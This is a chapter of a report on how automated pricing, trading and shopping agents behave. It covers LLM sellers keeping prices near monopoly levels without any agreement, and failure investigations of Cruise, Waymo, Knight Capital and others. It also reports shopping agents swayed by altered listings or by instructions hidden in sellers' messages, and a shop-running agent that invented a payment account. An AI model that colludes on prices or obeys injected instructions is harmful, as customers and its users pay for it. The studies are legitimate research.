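The objection about learning time doesn't apply to language models, AI systems that have already trained on huge amounts of text and respond to written instructions. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in almost the same market. Two sellers each used a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-4. In every period, each copy received the prices, sales and profits of the last 100 periods, the notes it had written in the previous period, and an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention retaliation or price wars, or that the rival was also a program.

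In December 2023 and January 2024, the researchers compared two versions of the instructions, running each version 21 times for 300 periods. One version repeated that the model should avoid anything that undermined profitability. The other added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices were above the competitive level under both, but much higher under the first, where profits came close to those of a monopolist. Missing information didn't explain the difference, because models given either version all answered yes when the researchers asked whether a lower price would sell more.

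A manager could easily write either sentence without thinking of collusion. Attempts to correct the effect may also fail. In spring 2025 the researchers added an instruction that profit now is better than profit later, which should encourage price cuts. The average price hardly changed, at 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it, and price wars came up more often in the models' notes.

Fish and colleagues also tested whether those notes affected prices. They returned to the early periods of finished runs, replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted its other notes, and ran the next step again. The model then set substantially higher prices than it had originally, so the concern about price wars helped raise prices. It is unknown where in the model's training that concern comes from.

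These models are old now, so a replication from February 2026 is more useful. With GPT-5.2 set to reason at length, the average price over 21 runs was 1.79, which is 71% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The average profit was only 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Fish and colleagues describe both as about halfway, which fits the medians better (56% for price and 60% for profit). The more capable model still kept prices above the competitive level, but it earned less than GPT-4 had under the same instructions.

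Real competitors may buy their software from different companies, so Lee ran markets with four sellers and models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a small DeepSeek model. These were the companies' cheapest models in September 2026, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 periods each time. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

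| The four sellers | Average price | Profit gain (monopoly = 100%) | Runs that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

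The GPT sellers made less money than competitive firms but charged more than a monopolist. In most of their runs, prices drifted to around 3.00, where the demand formula implies that only 7% of customers buy anything. Four of the Gemini runs also got stuck at 3.00, every Gemini seller's opening price. The models' notes described this as stable cooperation, although each firm earned less than half the competitive profit. A regulator who looked only at profits would have missed the markets that were worst for customers.

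Mixing the models didn't reliably protect customers, because mixed markets were on average about as collusive as uniform ones. Gemini and Claude together gained more than either did alone, while the market with one of each gained almost nothing. These differences are only suggestive, because none remains statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested. The differences between the uniform markets are much more certain.

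Retaliation seems to matter less here than in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues. After the first 30 periods, a Gemini seller cut its price after only 22% of new undercuts by a rival, and a Claude seller after 18%. Prices stayed high largely because the models stopped changing them. This may not be collusion under the strict definition, which requires punishment, though customers pay the same either way. The lack of frequent retaliation does make the high prices less secure, since a rival could undercut them without much risk. In Lee's mixed markets, DeepSeek undercut its rivals and earned the most, while Gemini, which kept prices highest, earned less than Claude. If shops chose software by its profits in mixed markets, many would pick DeepSeek, and prices were fairly low in a market where every seller used it.

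In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested ways to reduce collusion in a market where pairs of models chose how much to produce. According to Lee's summary, a written prohibition did not reduce collusion, but an outside system that enforced the rules did.

All these markets are simpler than the one a real online shop faces. The number of sellers is fixed, everyone sees every price, and no new firm can enter when profits are high. When Calvano and colleagues let a competitor enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60%, and punishments became so mild that cutting the price was profitable in a sizeable share of cases. Fish and colleagues found high prices even with random changes in demand and products of unequal quality. They also list companies that have adopted generative AI for pricing, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic. This makes the experiments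 relevant to real firms, but doesn't show that those airlines' software behaves the same way.

### Trading programs that hold back or run

A small change in the wording of instructions also affected bidding. In March 2024, Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, so competition should have pushed the bids up to that value. The average profit was 11.5% of the item's value when the instructions mentioned that lower bids bring higher profits, and 0.6% when they mentioned that higher bids win more often.

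Traders on a stock exchange can collude by buying less. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at £10.00 is really worth £10.40, and every 1,000 shares either of them buys raises the price for both by a penny. If they compete, each buys about 13,300 shares, the price rises to £10.27, and each makes about £1,780. If each buys only 10,000, the price rises to £10.20 and each makes £2,000. The people who sell to them then get seven pence less per share, and the price stays further from the share's real value.

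Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested whether programs would learn to trade less aggressively. They built a model of a market in which several speculators have private information, then replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs. The programs did learn to do this, without any agreement or communication, and made profits above the competitive level. Prices became less informative as a result.

The programs reached this outcome in two ways, depending on how much random trading there was. In a quiet market, they could infer from the price that another program had traded too much, and they punished it, much as the pricing programs did. In a noisy market, they couldn't infer this from the price, but they held back because of a flaw in how they learned. When an aggressive order lost a lot of money through bad luck, the program lowered its estimate of what such orders would earn and stopped placing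 them before it could learn that they were profitable on average. All the programs had this flaw, so they all held back. A regulator who searched for retaliation would find it only in the quiet market.

The same flaw can cause a panic. In the European Central Bank's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Kartik Anand, Sophia Kazinnik and two colleagues simulate AI investors deciding whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. If the economy is weak enough, the fund fails whatever they do. If it is strong enough, the fund survives even if everyone withdraws. In between, the fund survives if investors stay and fails if they all leave, so each investor's best choice depends on what the others do.

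The researchers compared Q-learning programs with language models. The Q-learning programs all withdrew, even when the economy was strong enough that nobody had a reason to. Suppose staying in the fund pays £120 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise, an average of £108, while withdrawing always pays £100. If a program has a correct estimate of £108 and a learning rate of 0.15, a single default lowers its estimate to 0.85 × £108, or about £92, and it then withdraws. Withdrawing doesn't show what staying would have paid, so only a random choice to stay can correct the mistake. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too.

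Speculators profit when they hold back together, whereas the fund's investors all lose by trapping themselves in a run.

The language models never withdrew when the economy was strong. But in the middle range, identical models with identical instructions formed different expectations about each other, so some stayed and others left. Economic theory has no single answer for that range, and the instructions gave the models no reason to prefer one expectation to another. When the researchers gave each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the economy, the models' expectations became more similar and they acted together. The same information made no difference to the Q-learning programs.

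This result helps test the Bank of England's concern that similar AI systems will all sell at once. Identical language models did not automatically act alike, whereas the simpler programs did, even without access to each other's reasoning. But the simulation covers only one decision in one kind of fund. Language models might act much more alike in a market where they all read the same alarming news story, because the story could give them the common expectation they lacked in the simulation.

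Central banks are building a larger simulation to study such questions. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, runs *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models will act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and the researchers will compare their choices with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The BIS plans to study what makes the managers' decisions similar, whether stress makes them more similar, and which interventions reduce the similarity. Breeden said in June that the work could also explore whether agents' goals should include public aims, and whether markets need a switch that halts trading everywhere if faulty models cause a meltdown.

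Project Logos was still under way in June 2026. Its comparison of language models with fixed rules should be valuable, because portfolios can be similar without AI being the cause. For example, both language models and rule-based managers may sell a bond that loses its credit rating. Only similarity beyond what the rules produce would be evidence of an effect specific to language models. The result will depend on how many different models and instructions the researchers include, and real firms keep theirs secret.

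### AI agents that shop and sell

Experiments with shopping agents work like A/B tests in online shops, except that the customer is a program. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built an imitation shop whose pages they controlled completely. AI agents looked at a page of similar products and chose one. Between trials the researchers randomly changed each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels to measure each attribute's effect separately.

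All the models tested favoured products in the top row, but they differed in which column they favoured. They tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to choose those the shop endorsed, for example with a recommendation badge. Like people, they generally favoured lower prices and better ratings, but the strength of these preferences varied greatly between models.

The researchers also had another AI system make small changes to a product's description to appeal to the shopping agents. In some cases the product's market share rose substantially, even though the product itself was the same. An agent that responds to such changes isn't fully serving its user, who wants a good product. The experiment can't show how much users would lose, since nobody used the products.

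One person who always picks from the top row has little effect on sellers. But if a million people use the same agent, its preference for the top row affects a large part of demand, and whoever controls the page can sell that position. *Institutional AI* cites Affonso (2026), who found that a platform and its sellers can independently learn complementary strategies for exploiting a shopping agent's weaknesses. For example, the platform might put its most profitable products where the agent tends to look, while sellers learn to write listings that it tends to choose. Shoppers would then pay more, even if the platform and sellers had no agreement to raise prices.

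Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) added agents on the other side of the sale. 100 customer agents looked for services such as restaurant meals, and 300 business agents answered their questions and made offers. Under ideal search conditions, the best models got customers close to the optimal result, but they did worse as the number of options grew. They also tended to take the first acceptable offer, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. Businesses in such a market would have a strong reason to invest in speed instead of quality, like the trading firms that race to be a few millionths of a second faster. Some models were easy to manipulate with instructions hidden in a seller's messages, while others resisted.

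Those results are for models from 2025, and newer ones may have weaker biases. A more lasting problem is that a shopper can't tell from a successful purchase whether her agent compared ten offers or took the first.

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic, which develops Claude, and the testing firm Andon Labs let an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers for about a month. It lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and once told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, it didn't accept the offer. In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer models and better tools made the business mostly profitable,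 though staff could still talk the agent into bad deals.

These trials are demonstrations rather than controlled experiments. They began with one shop and no human shopkeeper for comparison, and many of the customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed trying to trick the software. Because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions between the phases, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement. The trials revealed errors that no one had thought to put in a simulation, such as the invented account.

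### Testing programs together

Before Fish and colleagues let GPT-4 compete, they checked that it could run a shop with no rivals. In all three runs it found nearly the best price within 100 periods. A company that tested its pricing software this way would have good reason to approve it. The problem appeared only when a second seller used the same software. Similarly, one investor who leaves a fund too early loses a little money, but the fund may fail if a thousand do it. These experiments suggest that systems that are acceptable alone can do harm together, even when an ordinary test would find no fault in any of them.

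Testing the programs together is hard because results from markets where every seller uses the same model don't predict results from mixed markets. Four models can fill a market of four sellers in 35 different ways, of which Lee tried 11. Ten models, each with two versions of the instructions, would allow 8,855. If each combination took 16,000 model calls, as in Lee's tests, a full test would take about 142 million calls, and it would be out of date as soon as one company released a new model. Testers could sample the combinations that real sellers use, but only if the sellers disclosed their software. Without that disclosure, evidence of harm has to come from the markets themselves. It might appear as high prices or sudden withdrawals, even though every program is working as its owner intended.

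## Investigations of failures

After a serious failure, investigators can often work out what information the software received, what it did, and what should have stopped it. This helps show which of the five conditions for justified reliance failed, and a crash rate or an average trading cost doesn't include these details. Some of the failures described here led to federal investigations and large fines, while another was discovered by a biology laboratory trying to buy a book.

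### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. According to KTVU's *Cruise fined $500,000 for filing a false report about driverless car dragging pedestrian* (2024), the taxi ran over her and stopped, failed to detect her underneath, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

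Cruise attributes the second movement to its software misclassifying the frontal collision as a side impact. A car that has been scraped along the side should leave the traffic lane, because a stationary car can cause another crash, but a car that has run over a pedestrian should stay where it is. No person approved the decision to move, and nothing kept the car still until the software had located the woman.

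In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed this behaviour. It estimated in its recall report that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. On that estimate, a fleet that drove five million miles would have a 5 to 39% chance of such a collision, so even a long trial could easily have missed the fault.

The crash became a scandal because of what Cruise told the authorities. Its reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October after finding that Cruise had not disclosed important details, according to Self Drive News. In the 22 days between the crash and the suspension, Cruise's cars were on San Francisco's streets with the same fault. Cruise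 then lost its leaders and about a quarter of its staff, according to Fortune (2024).

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* (Rogerson, 2024) reports that they criticised the company's leadership and its "us-versus-them" mentality. But they found no intentional deception, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). By their account, Cruise's staff meant to rely on the full video to inform regulators, but connection problems interrupted it and nobody mentioned the dragging.

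In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. The firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out GM's. Ten months later, Cruise agreed to resolve a criminal charge that it had given NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation" (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). Cruise admitted submitting the false report and paid $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement (Claims Journal, 2024). Cruise's admission deserves more weight than the law firm's finding, because Cruise was paying the firm.

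NHTSA had already fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year's pedestrian* (2024). California's utilities commission, which also licenses robotaxis, settled with Cruise for $112,500. These sums are small for a GM subsidiary, and losing the permits cost the company far more. Cruise was not answerable here, because nobody outside the company could demand a repair for a fault they didn't know about.

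### Waymo and stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights are flashing or its stop sign is out. On 22 September 2025 a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car steered past the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and then along its whole left side. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media. Given how far Waymo's fleet had driven, NHTSA considered earlier similar incidents very likely.

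Waymo explained the failure in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features to stop them blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025 Waymo released an update that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and drove it on to clear the road. The features caused this only after Waymo changed another part of the software, so the condition that failed was stability.

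| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the update, which most of the fleet receives in mid-September |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a repair on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus in Austin after a remote assistant gives it a wrong answer |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a "recall query" to find out whether the repair was adequate |

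Most of the early evidence comes from Austin, Texas. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November from Austin ISD's lawyers, reports that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, about 1.5 times a week. In one case, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 cases came after 5 November, by which time Waymo had assured the school district that software updates were in place. Some of the cars in those five cases may not have had the updates yet, since Waymo did not finish installing them until 17 November.

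The district demanded that Waymo stop driving while buses were picking up and dropping off students. A district official said Waymo "disagreed". Topka (2025), writing for NHTSA in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, then asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times and whether it would file a recall. Waymo decided on the recall eight days later. It said it knew of no collisions and believed the repaired cars did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

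In early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and the total reached 24 by mid-January. That was five more in about five school weeks. At the earlier rate, there would have been seven or eight. If the repair had changed nothing, there would still be about a 24% chance of five or fewer. The repair may therefore have worked partly or not at all, but it did not fix the problem completely.

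### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account of the incident of 12 January, which Markey's office cited in its inquiry into remote staff. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, and three human drivers passed it in another lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth driver had passed the bus, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the extended stop signs, and the driver behind it did the same.

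The software correctly stopped, flagged its uncertainty and sent a clear question to a human assistant. It broke the law only after the assistant answered wrongly. The preliminary account doesn't include what the assistant could see, how long the assistant took to answer, or why the software accepted the answer. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The NTSB has since added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

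This incident also shows why illegal passes could continue even if the recall worked as designed. The recall dealt with cars that drove on because their software determined that they were blocking the bus. It wouldn't necessarily help a car whose remote assistant says there are no active signals. Before the incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to explain the role of remote assistance and hand over videos of any incident involving it.

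NHTSA's recall query covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the repair. That could be true even if incidents became less frequent, because the period after the repair was much longer. For example, if NHTSA knew of 20 incidents in the 13 weeks before Waymo finished the repair and 21 in the roughly 36 school weeks since, the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.5 to 0.6, while the fleet's mileage grew. The real counts aren't public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, notes that NHTSA marks the total as confidential.

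Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). That would be an improvement, although the period includes the summer holidays and a violation is cited only if a camera or police officer catches it. NHTSA has opened a recall query, which is a set of questions, and hasn't found that the repair failed. But Waymo's cars kept passing school buses illegally for months after the company announced a completed repair in November 2025, so for at least that long the announcement was poor evidence that they would stop.

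### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), had complete trading records when they investigated the flash crash. Their staff's report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), gives this sequence:

1. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, an investment fund began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows an index of large American companies. The fund's execution algorithm aimed to account for 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price.
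2. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first. From 2:41 they sold heavily to reduce their holdings, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes.
3. Few other buyers remained, so the fast traders passed contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
4. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contract for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to recover.
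5. By then the selling had spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs had stopped trading because prices were moving so sharply, and some orders met placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled them.

The fund's algorithm sold more when trading volume was high, as if high volume meant the market could absorb more selling. For example, if 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts among themselves until volume reached 50,000 a minute, it would sell 4,500, even though no new buyer had arrived. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas a similar-sized sale earlier that year, by people and programs that took account of price and time, had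 taken more than five hours.

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared trading on the afternoon of 6 May with the three days before it. They found that high-frequency traders didn't change how they traded when prices fell. Keeping their holdings small and selling quickly had worked well for them on ordinary days. On 6 May, the same behaviour limited each firm's losses by passing the contracts to other traders, but it added to the market's fall.

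People still disagree about how much the fund's sale mattered. The exchange objected that the sale made up only a small part of the day's trading. American authorities later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. The 2010 report doesn't mention him, so it left out a possible cause even though the investigators had complete records and worked for nearly five months.

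### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 began with an incomplete software installation, according to an SEC order of October 2013. The firm, which handled orders for other brokers, was installing new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme. A technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a flag, a marker inside each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

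When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. That function divided a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop when it had filled the total. But in 2005 Knight had moved the counter that made it stop, and hadn't retested Power Peg afterward. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than four million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. The firm lost over $460 million.

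Several things could have prevented this or reduced the damage. A second technician could have checked the servers, but Knight had no rule requiring it. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named Power Peg, but nobody had designed these emails as alerts and staff didn't act on them. Knight had also set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

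Knight failed to meet the condition that losses be limited. Any large firm will eventually install something wrongly, but a working $2 million cap would have stopped the program after a tiny fraction of its trades. The trading loss was 38 times the SEC's $12 million fine and forced Knight to find new investors within days.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket

Citigroup had people and controls in place to catch mistakes before they reached the market. On 2 May 2022 one of its traders in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, according to 2024 notices from the FCA and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of their value. Each unit was worth about $7,650, so the system created a basket worth $444 billion.

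A pop-up window displayed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling, and dismissed all the warnings. Other controls blocked $255 billion of the basket. The remaining $189 billion went to an execution algorithm, which began selling it in portions meant to last the rest of the day. By the time the trader cancelled the order, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times the intended amount. Stockholm's main share index briefly fell by about 8%.

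The algorithm executed the order as entered, and a person had approved that order. The approval was a weak check because the window let the trader accept hundreds of warnings without reading them, and the same warnings could appear for harmless orders. The regulators criticised the lack of a hard block on the whole basket, meaning one that nobody at the desk could override. They also found that staff who monitored trading took too long to pass on alerts. The two fines came to about £62 million.

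As at Knight, losses were not adequately limited, though the failure was less severe. The controls stopped more than half of the basket, and the algorithm sold slowly enough to give the trader time to cancel. If the algorithm had been designed to sell everything at once, the same mistake would have done far more damage.

### A book for $23 million and goods for a penny

Failures in online retail rarely lead to an official inquiry. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen described one such failure on his blog after a member of his laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, a book on developmental biology. Two Amazon sellers were offering new copies for more than a million dollars each. Eisen recorded the prices every day and worked out that one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's.

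Each full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. At that rate, a $100 price would pass $23 million after about 52 rounds. The book's listed price peaked at $23,698,655.93 before someone noticed and one seller's price dropped to $106.23.

Each rule makes sense on its own. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that the second didn't own a copy and charged 27% more than the first so that it could buy one from them if an order came in. The second rule worked as long as the first seller chose its price independently, but a program was setting that price based on the second seller's, so each increase led to another. Nobody lost money, since nobody would pay $23 million for the book, and a maximum price on either side would have stopped the increases.

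Prices that are too low do more harm, because customers accept them. On the evening of 12 December 2014, a fault in RepricerExpress, a pricing service from Northern Ireland, cut the prices of many products on Amazon's British site to a penny for about an hour. Shoppers quickly placed orders. Amazon cancelled most of them, but its warehouses had already sent out some of the goods. Small traders told newspapers that they faced heavy losses.

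The company apologised but didn't publish enough technical detail for outsiders to see why its software set prices at a penny. A minimum price should have prevented this, so either some sellers hadn't set one or the fault bypassed it. The sellers were separate businesses with different products, but their failures were correlated because they all relied on one program. Spreading stock over many products didn't protect a seller from this.

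### Comparing the failures

At Knight, a cheap and simple safeguard would have been enough, because the loss had one source and passed through one firm's systems. The safeguard has to be independent of the software it protects against. If the program that sends the orders also counts them, a fault in the program can also disable the count, as it did in Power Peg. A hard block at Citigroup and a minimum price set outside the repricing software would have worked the same way.

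The flash crash and the book price would have been much harder to prevent by testing one program at a time, because each program did roughly what its owner wanted. So did the simulated sellers, which did well alone but kept prices high together. The useful safeguard in Chicago was the exchange's ability to stop everyone's trading at once. Amazon was in a similar position with the book because it could see both sellers' prices, while each seller's program followed only the other's price.

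The incidents in which Waymo's cars passed buses show why a repair shouldn't be assumed to end a failure. Waymo found a specific cause, corrected it and told regulators about it, as a responsible company should. But the cause of some incidents wasn't necessarily the cause of the others. Only observations made after the repair could settle that, and some came from Austin's bus cameras, which Waymo didn't control. In the Cruise case, the company held the crucial video and regulators had to depend on its account. A dishonest account is worse than a failed repair because it prevents anyone from beginning to fix the problem.

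People also made several of these failures worse. The assistant in Michigan gave a wrong answer, the trader in London dismissed the warnings, and Knight's staff removed the code that worked. Each had too little information or too little time. The five-second halt in Chicago needed no human judgement. But one person cancelled Citigroup's order and another noticed the price of the book, so these cases support giving people better information and simpler controls rather than removing people from the process.

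### How failures come to light

Investigators hear about failures that are sudden, visible or expensive, which aren't a representative sample of what goes wrong. Austin's school district checked its bus footage for Waymos only after the Atlanta incident became public. Its bus drivers hadn't reported any violations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. All 519 of the district's buses had cameras. A district without cameras might have had just as many violations and found none.

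The selection effect is stronger in retail. Two pricing programs that push a book to $23 million attract attention, but two that raise it from $50 to $58 probably don't, even though customers pay the higher price. When a ranking hides good products for a year, no single event prompts an investigation. In trading, Knight couldn't conceal a loss of $460 million, but a private firm that loses £50,000 to a similar mistake has every reason to keep quiet. The small number of famous retail failures is therefore weak evidence that retail software fails less often than driverless cars or trading programs.

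Publicity can also make a system look worse than its alternative. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by drivers of all kinds, or about 3,500 in half a school year. Waymo's 24 passes by mid-January come to about 0.7% of that. Waymos broke this law less often than the average driver only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. Calculating Waymo's violation rate, or testing its claim to be better than human drivers, requires that number.

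## Studies of people: whom they trust and whether their review helps

People often rely on patchy evidence, such as news of a robotaxi passing a school bus, when deciding whether to trust software. Companies and regulators tend to respond to distrust by promising that a person will check the software's decisions. Researchers have studied whether people's trust matches how well a system works and whether such checks improve the results.

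### Calibrated trust

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. A driver who trusts a system too much may read messages while it steers, while a passenger who trusts too little may turn down a robotaxi and ride with someone more likely to crash. Trust should also change with the conditions. Someone who trusts a robotaxi equally on dry and icy streets may trust it too little on the dry ones and too much on the icy ones, even if their trust is about right on average.

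In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested how people react to an algorithm's mistakes. In several experiments, participants and a statistical model used application files to predict how well business students had done. Before choosing whether to stake a bonus on the model or on a person, participants saw how the model's predictions compared with the true results, how a person's did, both, or neither. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had just seen it beat the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

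Logg, Minson and Moore seemed to find the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise it. The advice was the same number for everyone, but some participants believed that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards it:

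weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 160 pounds, is advised 180 and settles on 170 gives the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, participants gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

The main difference is that Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Dietvorst's participants were also more willing to use the model if they hadn't seen its results. Logg and colleagues found a weaker preference for the algorithm when the alternative was the participant's own judgement instead of another person's. National security professionals, who make forecasts for a living, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

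If these results hold outside the laboratory, trust depends heavily on which errors people can see. A shopper rarely notices a ranking program's mistakes, so she may keep trusting a poor program. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus makes the news, and people may then reject a car that drives better than they do.

Dietvorst and colleagues later found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A stop button in a robotaxi might similarly reassure passengers, even if it prevents no crashes.

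### Surveys of drivers, investors and shoppers

Most people in America and Britain are wary of driverless cars, though how wary depends on the question asked. The American motoring association AAA asks about fear every year, and its *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern* reports the 2025 results, from a sample of 888 adults according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) covers 5,119 adults. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 people in February and March 2026 for *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*. YouGov polled 1,000 British adults in October 2025.

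| Survey | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Whether people would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, would trust it or were unsure | Six in ten afraid, 13% would trust it |
| Pew Research Center | How comfortable people would be riding in a driverless car | 7% extremely or very, 16% somewhat, 71% not too or not at all |
| Batur and Pendyala | "How comfortable you would feel" riding alone in an autonomous vehicle, with a neutral option | 25% somewhat or very comfortable |
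| YouGov | Whether people would choose a taxi with or without a human driver at equal cost and convenience | 85% with, 6% without |

AAA's 13% is often quoted as the share of Americans who trust driverless cars, but respondents could not answer "somewhat". *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, reports a more alarming figure: 81% are "concerned" about sharing the road with driverless cars. But concern is milder than distrust, and someone who is concerned could still happily ride in one. Answers can be more favorable when the question compares the car with a particular driver. In Nationwide's *U.S. Roads Feel Less Predictable as Driving Behavior Worsens* (2026), 40% of parents would trust an autonomous vehicle over their own teenager in some situations.

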